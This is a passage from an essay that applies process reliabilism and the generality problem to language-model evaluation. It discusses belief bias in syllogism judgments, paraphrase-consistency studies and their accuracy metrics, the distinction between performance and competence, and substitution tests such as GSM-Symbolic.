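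Wallbridge's remedy is to match parts of the evidence with parts of the belief. Someone sees £200 on the kitchen table, then sees Sam arrive with an oddly shaped box, then hears an electric guitar from Tina's room, and concludes that Tina has bought a guitar from Sam for £200. The money supports only the part about the price. Wallbridge requires every such link to be reliable, including Henry's link from something looking like a barn to its being a barn. Similarly, if a model answers from several documents, a tester could check separately how well it extracts the buyer, the seller and the price.

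Tolly thinks even this is too lenient. Someone might recognise one exact shade of red perfectly but misjudge every other shade. Each step leading to her belief that she sees a red barn of that shade could be reliable, but Tolly doubts that she knows the barn's colour. He is writing about knowledge rather than justification, and he requires reliability for several pairs of content and evidence at once, from the exact pair to broader ones that resemble it. He doesn't require reliability everywhere, so a man who misjudges only violet can usually know that something is orange. But if the man lives on a planet where 80 percent of things are violet, he no longer knows this, because most of the similar judgements he could easily have made would be wrong.

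Tolly's condition would cover the trout argument, other arguments about fish, and perhaps arguments of the same form about anything. This is close to how people already assess a model, since they are more impressed by a correct answer if the model also answers similar questions correctly. However, Tolly does not say exactly how similar two contents must be, and he leaves open whether similarity can be analysed any further. We therefore still have to decide how finely to sort inferences, because we have to decide which arguments are similar enough to count.

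McEvoy (2005), in *Belief-independent processes and the generality problem for reliabilism*, groups contents by whether they are equivalent for the perceiver. He treats a process like perception as a function from information about the outside world to beliefs. Two runs belong to the same type when they start from perceptually equivalent scenes and produce beliefs of the same kind. Seeing a maple today and one that looks just like it tomorrow would then count as one process. Inference takes other beliefs as inputs, so McEvoy's proposal doesn't cover it directly, but the obvious counterpart is to group premises that the reasoner treats alike. Experiments can show which premises a model treats alike.

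### Ukuleles and candles

Lyons would reject most of these types. In his view, Comesaña offers a theory of how well evidence indicates the truth, not a theory of processes, because it ignores how a person gets from e to p. Psychologists do distinguish some processes by their inputs. Recognising faces seems to differ from recognising other objects, and judging that there are three dots seems to differ from judging that there are thirty. But as Lyons observes, nobody thinks that people recognise ukuleles by one process and candles by another. The type "inferences about trout" looks just as artificial.

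A defender of content typing can stop sorting inferences by subjects such as ukuleles and candles and still sort them by content. Lyons accepts that some contents, such as faces, words and social exchanges, may trigger special algorithms. He denies only that a difference in content automatically makes a difference in process. Some features, such as whether a conclusion is believable, also depend on content without being tied to one subject. Arguments about trout, students or taxes can all have believable or unbelievable conclusions. Lyons uses a similar feature when he describes how a man comes to accept what he hears on television, since his parameters include how well it agrees with what the man already believes. If a psychological law describes how believability affects reasoning, then Lyons's theory should put arguments with believable conclusions and arguments with unbelievable ones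 into different types.

### Content effects in people

A content effect is a change in reasoning accuracy caused by subject matter when the logical form stays the same. People show large content effects. Many people who are told that all students read and that some people who read also write essays will conclude that some students write essays. Far fewer will conclude that some students are professors if they are told that all students read and that some people who read are professors. Both arguments have the same invalid form. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites a classic experiment by Jonathan Evans and others in which people wrongly accepted invalid arguments about 90 percent of the time if the conclusion was believable. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect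 was weaker.

The psychologist Peter Wason devised another task, in which four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule. The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with something other than a 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D, but they are much more likely to add the 3 than the 7. They do far better when the cards stand for people in a bar and show beer, soda, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. In one study that Lampinen and colleagues cite, even academic mathematicians got the version with arbitrary letters and numbers right less than half the time.

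### Content effects in models

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems on these patterns and gave them to people and to models such as Chinchilla and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old. Both did well on very simple inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, and content had no detectable effect on accuracy. On syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments like the one about trout, every model did better when the logically correct answer agreed with common belief. Most models also did better on Wason problems with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, although the evidence was marginal for two of them. So content can affect accuracy on hard tasks without measurably affecting it on easy ones.

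Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten newer open models and also looked inside them. They built 1,280 syllogisms from all 64 combinations of premises in classical logic, using ten sets of related terms such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half had conclusions that are true in the real world, and half had false ones. The models had to say whether each argument was valid. For Qwen2.5-32B, one of the larger models in the study, the percentages of correct answers were:

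| Argument | Conclusion | Answering directly | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Plausible | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Invalid | Implausible | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Invalid | Plausible | 67.5 | 86.6 |
| Valid | Implausible | 60.9 | 93.1 |

Belief and logic agree in the top two rows and conflict in the bottom two. The researchers' measure of the content effect equals the average accuracy in the top two rows minus the average in the bottom two. It was 0.348 when the model answered directly and 0.096 when it reasoned in writing first.

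To find out why, they took the model's average internal activity when it answered "valid" and subtracted its average activity when it answered "invalid", which gave a direction in the space of possible activity. They found a second direction in the same way for statements the model called true or false. In two models they examined closely, these directions were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. The validity direction was much less similar to the directions for two control concepts, one of them harmlessness.

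The causal test added or subtracted the plausibility direction while a model was judging validity. In some of the later layers, this reversed a large share of the model's verdicts. The intervention changes only the model's internal activity and leaves the argument as it was, whereas a correlation between belief and error could have another cause, such as believable arguments being easier.

The team also tried to remove the bias by pushing the model's activity away from the plausibility task and towards the validity task. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 percent, so the intervention mostly spread the errors more evenly. If overall accuracy is still the plain average of the four groups, accuracy must have risen from about 64 to 79 percent where belief and logic conflict and fallen from about 99 to 86 percent where they agree.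 Written reasoning worked much better, raising accuracy to about 90 percent in the conflicting cases while leaving it at 99 percent in the others.

Across the models, the two directions were no less similar when the models reasoned in writing. Written steps seem to reduce the bias without separating the two concepts, at least in the activity just before the answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the bias arises because most valid arguments in the training text also have true premises, which gave the models few chances to learn the difference.

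Another model in the study, Qwen3-14B, lost nearly all of its content effect when it wrote out its reasoning, and a leading model of late 2026 may well show none on two-premise syllogisms. Lampinen and colleagues' findings on easy and hard tasks suggest that the effect is more likely to appear in longer and harder arguments.

### Everyday reasoning in people and 46 models

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on short everyday scenarios. In one, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. People chose "colder" 79 percent of the time, but less than 1 percent of the time when the scenario had stew instead of coffee.

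Across the main set of scenarios, people averaged 71 percent, while GPT-5.2 scored 87 percent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 percent. The smaller Gemma-4-12b scored 61 percent, but it came closest to the human pattern of successes and errors. In a second group of 70 people, participants who got a question wrong tended to get it wrong again when they saw it later, so carelessness alone does not explain the errors.

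To study the mechanism, the researchers looked at attention heads, the model components that carry information from one part of the text to another. For each problem they wrote three variants that changed a relation that matters to the answer, such as "north of" to "south of", and three that changed an object that should not matter, such as a painting to a mountain. They then copied the activity of one head at a time from a variant into the original problem. They classed a head as content-sensitive if copying from the object variants changed the answer more, and as abstraction-sensitive if copying from the relation variants changed it more.

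Switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced the similarity between Gemma's answers and people's much more than switching off random heads did. Switching off the abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off random ones. The pattern held across 15 models, and switching off the content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more.

This is good evidence that the subject of a question can affect how some models process it, which is what Lyons's objection requires. It is weaker evidence that the content effects are mistakes. Unlike the validity of a syllogism, what happens to the stew can't be determined from the form of the scenario, and a reader may reasonably assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat it. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge some ambiguity, and they asked only which ending was more likely. The most accurate models also resembled people less, because they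 avoided many human errors, and the researchers could not inspect how those models worked.

### When an average describes neither group

An invented example shows why the choice of type matters. A model judges 200 syllogisms, 50 for each combination of valid or invalid argument and believable or unbelievable conclusion. It is right on 96 of the 100 in which belief and logic agree and on 70 of the 100 in which they conflict. Its overall score is 83 percent, which is not its accuracy on either group. The overall score also depends on the proportion of each group in the test. If belief and logic had agreed in nine out of ten arguments, the same model would have scored 93.4 percent.

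Even the 96 percent may not be the reliability of a single process. Perhaps the model answers from belief alone on a share b of the questions and reasons about the rest with accuracy a. Belief always gives the right answer when it agrees with logic and the wrong one when it doesn't, so:

b + (1 − b)a = 0.96
(1 − b)a = 0.70

Subtracting gives b = 0.26, so a is about 0.95. On this account, 26 of the 96 correct answers in the easier group involve no reasoning, while all 70 in the harder group come from reasoning. So although the harder group has the lower score, a correct answer there is better evidence of how the model reached it. The scores also fit a single process that belief influences slightly every time. Scores alone can't distinguish these accounts, which is one reason interventions inside the model are useful.

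Someone using the model can't tell whether belief and logic conflict in their case, because that depends on whether the argument is valid, which is what they are asking. But they can see whether the model's verdict agrees with belief. Among the 100 arguments with believable conclusions, the model correctly calls 48 of the valid ones valid and wrongly calls 15 of the invalid ones valid. Its verdict of "valid" is therefore right in 48 of 63 cases, or 76 percent. It calls the other 37 arguments invalid and is right about 35 of them, or 95 percent. For unbelievable conclusions, the figures are the same with the verdicts reversed. A verdict that goes against belief is thus much more likely to be right than one that agrees with it. For the direct answers of Qwen2.5-32B, the same calculation shows that about 98 percent of verdicts against belief are right, compared with 73 percent of those that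 agree with it, again assuming that half the arguments are valid.

### A rule for splitting types

These examples suggest splitting a type of inference by content only where the mechanism or the reliability differs. Inferences about ukuleles and candles would then belong to the same type, while inferences with believable conclusions would be a different type from those with unbelievable ones. However, this rule could let people choose types after seeing the results, and a developer could keep splitting until every failure had its own category.

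As it stands, the rule allows this because, like Beebe's, it permits dividing a type into right and wrong answers. Requiring a large difference in reliability doesn't help. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* proves that any threshold below 50 percentage points still permits such a division. The right answers are 100% reliable as a group and the wrong answers 0%, so the right answers differ from the type's average by at least 50 points if the type is right at most half the time, and the wrong answers do otherwise.

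Banning types that mention the outcome isn't enough either, as the maple tree example showed for Beebe's rule. Suppose a model calls every argument valid. It is always right about valid arguments, including new ones, and we can identify those arguments without looking at its answers. But the model responds to valid and invalid arguments in exactly the same way, so it would be absurd to treat its judgements of valid ones as a separate, perfectly reliable process.

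A difference in reliability isn't enough to justify sorting inferences by a feature of their content. The feature should also meet three conditions. First, one must be able to identify it from the question and the answer without knowing whether the answer is right. This rules out sorting answers into right and wrong ones. Second, changing the feature while keeping the logical form must change how the model processes the question. A model that always says "valid" fails this condition. Third, the difference in reliability must show up again on questions that weren't used to find it. This rules out chance differences, such as when a model happens to do badly on five arguments about otters.

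Believability does well on all three. Readers can usually judge it from the conclusion alone, experimenters can change it by swapping nouns, and the steering experiments show that models respond to something very like it. Believability comes in degrees, so someone still has to choose a cutoff. But they can choose it before the test, and a critic can repeat the test with a different one.

### Whether "water" and "H2O" have the same content

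Sorting inferences this way assumes that one can tell when two premises have the same content. "The glass contains water" and "the glass contains H2O" seem to have the same content, since water is H2O and the two sentences are true in the same circumstances. Their content is identical if content is just the set of circumstances in which a sentence is true.

But a person who has never learned chemistry can believe that a glass contains water without believing that it contains H2O. Someone told that the glass contains H2O can infer almost directly that it contains hydrogen, while someone told that it contains water also needs to know what water is made of. A model might therefore use a different process for each wording. The terms also differ in ordinary use, since ice is H2O but someone who asks for a glass of water does not expect ice.

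A stricter standard works better for testing. Two wordings have the same content for a given question if a competent reader can go from one to the other without using any fact that the question leaves out. "No fish are mammals" and "not a single fish is a mammal" meet this standard, but "water" and "H2O" meet it only if the question states that water is H2O. Even then, swapping them can change whether a sentence is true. "Ann believes that the glass contains water" can be true while "Ann believes that the glass contains H2O" is false, so a model that gives different answers about Ann may be reasoning well.

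### What rewording and substitution can show

A paraphrase test rewords a question without changing its meaning and checks whether the answer stays the same. Both versions have the same content, so they belong to the same class of contents, however narrowly one defines it. If a model answers "yes" to one wording of a yes-or-no question and "no" to the other, one of the two answers must be wrong. If this happens on 20 percent of pairs, at least 10 percent of all the answers are wrong, and the tester can work this out without knowing any of the correct answers.

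Giving the same answer to both wordings is much weaker evidence of good reasoning. A model that judges arguments by whether their conclusions are believable can pass every paraphrase test, because rewording a conclusion does not make it less believable. Passing shows only that the answer doesn't depend on the particular words.

A substitution test replaces names, numbers, predicates or premises and checks that the answer stays the same or changes as logic requires. Because the content changes, the test measures how wide a range of content the type covers. In the argument "All trout are fish, and no fish are mammals, so no trout are mammals", replacing "trout" with "salmon" should not change the verdict. Replacing "all trout are fish" with "no trout are fish" should change it, because the conclusion is still true but no longer follows. A model that relies on whether the conclusion is believable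 will still judge the argument valid.

If a tester replaces "trout" only with "salmon", "herring" or "cod", every conclusion is believable, so a model could pass hundreds of such tests without reasoning from the premises. Replacing "trout" with "dolphins" keeps the form but makes the conclusion unbelievable, so a few substitutions like this would show whether the model also succeeds when people don't already believe the conclusion.

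## Rewording the question

The meaning of a changed answer in a paraphrase test depends on how the tester wrote and checked the rewordings and how they graded the answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues describe each step in detail. They tested 13 models on four benchmarks, SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics).

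### How the test works

1. Write the rewordings. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each question several times. Each time it followed either a hint about structure, such as reordering the clauses, or a requested tone, such as formal or casual.
2. Remove near copies. The researchers divided the number of shared words by the length of the shorter text and kept a rewording only if the result was below 0.8. A ten-word rewording that shares eight words with a longer original would therefore go.
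3. Check that the meaning is the same. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the two versions could replace each other. A second model, trained to recognise when one text follows from another, then had to find that each version followed from the other.
4. Fix the sampling method. Models often pick the next piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The researchers turned this off.
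5. Grade the answers. For mathematics, a program treated equivalent forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. For the factual questions, four models labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a label counted only if at least three of them agreed, including both of OpenAI's. (All four judges were also among the models under test.)
6. Compare the answers to each question across its wordings, and only then calculate averages.

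The third step has to check that each version of the question follows from the other, because a one-way check would miss either lost details or added ones. Suppose a word problem says that Ann buys 12 red apples. If the rewording says that she buys 12 apples, it follows from the original but has lost a detail that may matter later in the problem. If the rewording says that she buys 12 red apples and eats one, the original follows from it, but the rewording has added a fact.

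Five people also checked about 1,250 pairs by hand. They agreed with the automatic pipeline on 98.0 percent of pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9 percent from SimpleQA, 94.6 percent from MATH-500 and 92.4 percent from GSM8K.

### Five kinds of accuracy

With several wordings per question, there are at least five ways to calculate a score:

- Original accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right in the benchmark's own wording.
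- Average accuracy is the share of wordings it gets right, calculated for each question and then averaged over the questions.
- Majority-vote accuracy is the share of questions for which its most common answer is right.
- Best-case accuracy is the share of questions it gets right in at least one wording.
- Strict accuracy is the share of questions it gets right in every wording.

Suppose a model answers four questions in five wordings each:

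| Question | Wordings right | Original wording | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | right | right |
| 2 | 5 of 5 | right | right |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | right | right |
| 4 | 0 of 5 | wrong | wrong |

Original accuracy is 75 percent because the model gets three of the four questions right in their original wording. Average accuracy is 13 out of 20, or 65 percent. Majority-vote and best-case accuracy are both 75 percent, and strict accuracy is 50 percent.

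The model's original accuracy of 75 percent is partly due to luck. If the benchmark's writers had chosen one of the two wordings of question 3 that the model gets wrong, its original accuracy would have been 50 percent. The other four scores would have stayed the same.

Faghih and colleagues also compare individual answers. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the answer to the original wording differs from the most common answer. It is zero in the table, but would be 25 percent if the original wording of question 3 were one of the two failures. Two flip rates show the direction of the change: the share of originally correct answers that become wrong under the majority vote, and the share of originally wrong answers that become correct. If ten out of 100 answers change from correct to wrong and ten others change from wrong to correct, accuracy stays the same but the mismatch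 rate is at least 20 percent.

### Stable averages, unstable answers

Rewording changed the models' overall scores only a little. Average and majority-vote accuracy were usually within 5 points of original accuracy, and never more than 7.3 points away. Individual answers changed much more. Faghih and colleagues report mismatch rates of up to 23 percent, and in up to 47 percent of the sets of wordings a model gave conflicting answers. These are the percentages for four of the models on TruthfulQA:

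| Model | Original | Average | Majority vote | Best case | Strict | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 | 85.7 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2 | 61.3 | 62.4 | 75.5 | 44.1 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 55.8 | 56.3 | 72.2 | 40.2 | 16.4 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 16.9 | 18.3 | 16.9 | 37.4 | 7.0 | 23.1 |

Of the questions that GPT-4.1 got right in the original wording, about 77 percent stayed right in every other wording (58.5 / 76.3). On SimpleQA the figure was about 65 percent. So even for the strongest model in the study, a quarter to a third of its correct factual answers depended on how someone had phrased the question. (For the two mathematics benchmarks the paper prints two conflicting sets of strict scores. For example, it gives GPT-4.1 both 70.0 and 87.2 percent on GSM8K.)

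Qwen-3 1.7B has the highest mismatch rate, 23 percent, even though its original and majority-vote accuracy are identical. Based on its flip rates, about 5.7 percent of all questions went from right to not right and about 5.7 percent went the other way, which accounts for only half of its mismatches. In the other half, the model switched between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer. Nearly all of its mismatches on SimpleQA, where it got only about 1 percent of questions right, were of this kind. These switches are a sign of instability, but they make the mismatch rate higher than the share of questions that changed between right and not right.

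The GSM8K results also raise the possibility that some rewordings changed the problem. Average accuracy was 3.3 to 6.4 points below original accuracy for all 13 models, although their original accuracy ranged from 63 to 95 percent. A loss this even would be expected if about one rewording in 20 had changed the problem, because every model's answer would then fail to match the stored solution. In the human check, people disagreed with the pipeline most often on GSM8K, which is consistent with this explanation.

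The researchers repeated the GSM8K test with a stricter filter, keeping only rewordings that both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 accepted. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1 to 2.0 percent and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7 to 1.4 percent. LLaMA-3 8B's rate hardly changed, from 13.7 to 13.1 percent. So faulty rewordings probably caused a third to a half of the strong models' mismatches on this benchmark, but very few of the weak model's.

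Larger models were generally more consistent, and written reasoning usually improved consistency too. With reasoning turned on, Qwen-3 8B's mismatch rate fell from 15.7 to 8.0 percent on TruthfulQA and from 8.4 to 2.2 percent on MATH-500, but rose from 16.3 to 20.2 percent on SimpleQA. This may be because SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, which a model can't work out if it doesn't know them.

### Other tests, and the newest models

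An earlier, simpler test found larger drops in accuracy. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) took about 600 multiple-choice science questions and had two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, each answer questions that the other had reworded, with one rewording per question. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. The largest drop, from 84 to 74 percent, was for Mistral on the easier questions.

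Navarro Carranza suggests that the models may have memorised the benchmark or relied on superficial patterns in its wording. But the automatic checks only confirmed that each rewording existed, differed from the original and was long enough. A manual inspection found rewordings that had added or left out information, and some errors seemed to come from the rigid answer format. The study's results don't show how much of the drop these faults explain.

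In both studies, rewording sometimes helped, which should almost never happen if memorised wording were the whole explanation. For example, the majority vote was right on 13.5 percent of the TruthfulQA questions that GPT-4.1 had missed in their original wording. Faghih and colleagues conclude that some apparent signs of memorisation may instead be sensitivity to wording.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, reworded 100 school mathematics problems at five levels of severity. The models' accuracy fell only slightly. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 98.0 percent on the original problems and 96.5 percent on the rewordings, with heavier rewordings given more weight. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 94.3 to 91.7 percent, and Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four models, fell by about 4 points.

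Strict accuracy must be interpreted more carefully than these averages because it falls as the tester adds wordings. If a model has an independent 95 percent chance of getting each wording right, it gets all of five right 77 percent of the time and all of ten right 60 percent of the time. Rewordings of one question aren't independent, so the actual drop is smaller. Still, a model can look inconsistent simply because it is less accurate. To reduce this problem, *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) compared models on the 43 mathematical theorems that all of them correctly judged true in the standard wording. At least one rewording changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 41.9 percent of these theorems, compared with 4.7 percent for DeepSeek V3.

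This comparison is much fairer, but every theorem in the test is true, so a model that always answered "true" would be perfectly consistent. Some of the difference between the two models could therefore come from how readily each answers "true". Adding false statements to the test would help show whether it does.

Almost all of these models are older or smaller than the best models of late 2026, and there is much less evidence about newer ones. In *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 77 out of 100 on reworded questions and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 74. The paper warns that Opus wrote the rewordings, so they might suit its style. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that rate how well a robot has followed an instruction by rewording the instruction. Turning on reasoning made GPT-5.1's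 ratings more stable and Claude Sonnet 4.6's less stable.

The most recent evidence comes from a creative task. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to imagine a creature on another planet and scored how novel the result was. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.26 with the standard prompt and between 3.80 and 6.57 with five other wordings, so wording can still affect what a current model writes. This isn't evidence of unreliable reasoning, because the task has no correct answer and the prompts differ slightly in meaning. For example, the highest-scoring wording asked for an "organism", which could be a plant.

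The trends with model size and reasoning suggest that the leading models of 2026 have lower mismatch rates than GPT-4o, at least in mathematics.

### What a pass or a failure shows

A model that has thoroughly memorised the capital of France will name it however the question is worded. It may also recognise a reworded version of a familiar maths problem and reproduce the stored solution. Passing a paraphrase test is therefore evidence against reliance on memory of the exact wording, but not against reliance on memory in general. Changing the names and numbers in a problem tests more directly whether the model is relying on a memorised solution.

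A model can also reason well and still fail the test, because the rewording may have changed the question's meaning, as probably happened in GSM8K. Thomas and Thomas looked for such cases in MathCheck, a published benchmark, by flagging rewordings that at least three of four models got wrong after getting the original right. They found four faulty rewordings in 129 groups, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. The method is easy to apply, but most models may also fail a rewording because it is harder to understand, so someone still has to read the flagged ones.

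A marking program may also reject a correct answer because the model wrote a sentence instead of the expected single letter. If this happens in only one wording, the model looks inconsistent and gets no credit for the question under strict accuracy, which makes that score especially sensitive to errors in the test.

Answers could also change because of random sampling. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, a follow-up to the first study, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions in seven wordings, five times per wording, so they could compare the effect of rewording a question with the effect of repeating it. Rewording a question changed correctness more often than repeating it did in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, for example, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6 percent of the time when the wording was the same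 and 17.2 percent of the time when it was different.

Chance therefore explains some but not most of the variation in that example. Even with random sampling turned off, correctness changed in 0.2 to 4.9 percent of cases when the researchers repeated the same prompt, because the software that runs the models isn't perfectly deterministic. So a tester should always repeat the original wording as well, to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

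The model may also have trouble reading the question. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied typing errors rather than rewordings. When they mistyped one letter in every tenth word, GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 90.8 to 81.5 percent. With reasoning turned on, the drop was larger, from 90.5 to 75.8 percent. Adding "um" or "you know" had little effect.

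A typing error breaks a familiar word into unusual pieces, which attract too much of the model's attention. When researchers restored both the internal representation of the original words and the original attention pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, the model recovered about 71 percent of the accuracy it had lost on GSM8K. The margin of error is wide because they used only 100 problems, but the result suggests that the model could have solved many of them if it had processed the misspelled words correctly.

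### Performance and competence

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) draw a distinction between performance and competence that is useful for thinking about such failures. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without being competent, and a student who knows the material can fail because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf argue that people who study language models readily accept that a model can perform well without competence, but tend to overlook that a competent model can perform badly.

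They describe three kinds of "auxiliary factor" that can make a competent model fail. One is an extra demand in the task. To test whether a model is sensitive to grammar, an experimenter can ask it which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or check which one the model assigns a higher probability. Hu and Frank, whose work they cite, found that comparing probabilities often gave better results, presumably because the model doesn't also have to make an explicit judgement about grammar.

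Another factor is limited computation. A model that fails when it has to answer at once may succeed when it can write out intermediate steps. The last factor is interference between mechanisms. In one experiment, a small network learned a general method for a kind of addition, but answers it had memorised earlier kept disrupting that method until further training removed them. Similarly, in a paraphrase test, a benchmark's familiar wording could trigger a memorised wrong answer, while a new wording would leave the model to work the problem out.

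Without limits, anyone could excuse any failure by blaming an auxiliary factor, so Millière and Rathkopf require that the factor actually reduce performance and be conceptually independent of the ability under test. Suppose a model solves a word problem but fails when a rewording introduces a double negative. The double negative is an auxiliary demand if the test is about arithmetic, but in a test of deduction, understanding negation is part of the ability, so the failure counts against the model.

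It also helps to look inside the model, as Zhu and colleagues did, to check whether the suspected factor caused the failure. Without such evidence, it is only a hypothesis that the model was competent but misread the question.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests that people may expect near-perfect performance from a model before they call it competent, while ignoring mistakes when they judge human competence. Judging a model by strict accuracy risks this double standard. Faghih and colleagues had people check the rewordings but not answer the questions, so there is no human score for comparison. GPT-4.1's 58.5 percent on TruthfulQA is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of competence, but it is still useful for deciding whether to rely on the model.

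### Poor recall or an unreliable process

Faghih and colleagues treat best-case accuracy as a measure of "latent knowledge". They argue that even one correct answer shows that a model has stored the information, because there are thousands of cities and it is very unlikely to name the capital of France by chance. On this view, a model that succeeds on only some wordings has stored the answer but doesn't always retrieve it.

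This argument is persuasive for questions with many plausible answers, but it fails for yes-or-no questions, where a model that guesses independently each time has a 97 percent chance of being right in at least one of five wordings. The argument also fits mathematics less well. A model that solves a new word problem in three wordings out of five probably hasn't stored the answer. It seems to have a working method that it applies inconsistently.

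The researchers tested whether a model could recover this latent knowledge if it reworded each SimpleQA question before answering. The share of correct answers rose for six of seven models, but most of those six also attempted many more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent while its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19 to 15 percent. This looks more like extra guessing than better recall. GPT-4.1 is a better example of improved recall because its correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points with almost no increase in wrong ones.

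A model can store a fact but produce it unreliably, just as people often know a name but can recall it only some of the time. "Knowledge" in this sense means what the person or model has stored, whereas process reliabilism judges an answer by how it was produced. If a model produces a stored fact in only 60 percent of wordings, then its process for answering that question is right 60 percent of the time, and the stored fact doesn't help a user who happens to choose one of the other wordings.

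The three successful wordings of question 3 may involve a different and more reliable process, since a different wording can activate different mechanisms. But as with content, a difference in results alone doesn't justify treating them as a separate type. Some features of wording may justify one, though. Thomas and Thomas report that Claude Sonnet failed on 16.7 percent of rewordings that reversed a comparison, such as "0 ≤ √x" for "√x ≥ 0", while GPT-4o failed on none. GPT-4o did worse than Claude when a rewording replaced a term with its definition. If these differences hold up on other theorems, it would be reasonable to rate a model's reliability separately for each kind of wording.

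An inconsistent process matters less when something can check the answers. If p is the chance of a correct answer in a randomly chosen wording, the chance that k independently chosen wordings all produce correct answers is pᵏ, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For question 3, p is 0.6, so with five new wordings these chances are about 8 percent and 99 percent. Someone with a proof checker can try several wordings and keep whichever answer it accepts, but someone with no way to check has to rely on the first answer.

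This difference can also reverse the ranking of two models. On a benchmark of calls to software tools, the follow-up by Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly the same average accuracy across wordings. GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead when a model had to succeed on all five wordings, but 6.8 points behind when succeeding on one was enough.

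## Replacing names, numbers and premises

A substitution test can expose a memorised answer even if the model gives that answer to every rewording of the question. In an invariance test, the replacement does not change the right answer, so the model should give the same answer again. In a required-change test, the replacement changes the right answer to one the tester can calculate, and the model should give the new answer.

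Take a very simple problem. Ann has 14 pens and gives 5 away. How many does she have now? Imagine three ways of reaching the answer, 9. A model may have memorised "9" and produce it whenever a question looks enough like this one. It may follow a surface pattern, which is to start with the first number and subtract every later one. Or it may use a general procedure, which works out what each sentence does to the number of pens. This is how the three would do on four changed versions:

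| Version | Right answer | Memorised answer | Surface pattern | General procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| "Ann" becomes "Boris" | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 14 becomes 23 | 18 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| "gives 5 away" becomes "receives 5" | 19 | 9 | 9 | 19 |
| Adds "3 of the pens are blue" | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The memorised answer never changes, so it passes both tests in which the answer should stay the same and fails both in which it should change. The surface pattern gives the right answer after a new name or a new number, but fails when the verb changes or an irrelevant number is added. Replacing only names and numbers therefore can't distinguish the surface pattern from the general procedure.

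Researchers can run such tests without knowing any right answers. If a problem subtracts 5 from 14, changing the 14 to 23 should raise the answer by 9, whatever it was before. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and use it when a program's correct output is hard to establish. It misses errors that are the same both times. A model that always adds would answer 19 and then 28, which also differ by 9.

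### School problems with new numbers

The best-known study of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, mostly at Apple. The team turned 100 word problems from GSM8K into templates with slots for names and numbers. The templates included conditions, such as that a division must come out whole. A program filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 tests of 100 problems each. The team gave the tests to 25 models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview.

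Scores varied from test to test, with a gap between best and worst of more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 problems was toward the high end of the model's scores on the new versions, although the difference was negligible for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into the training text, and that the models were matching problems to similar ones they had seen rather than reasoning formally.

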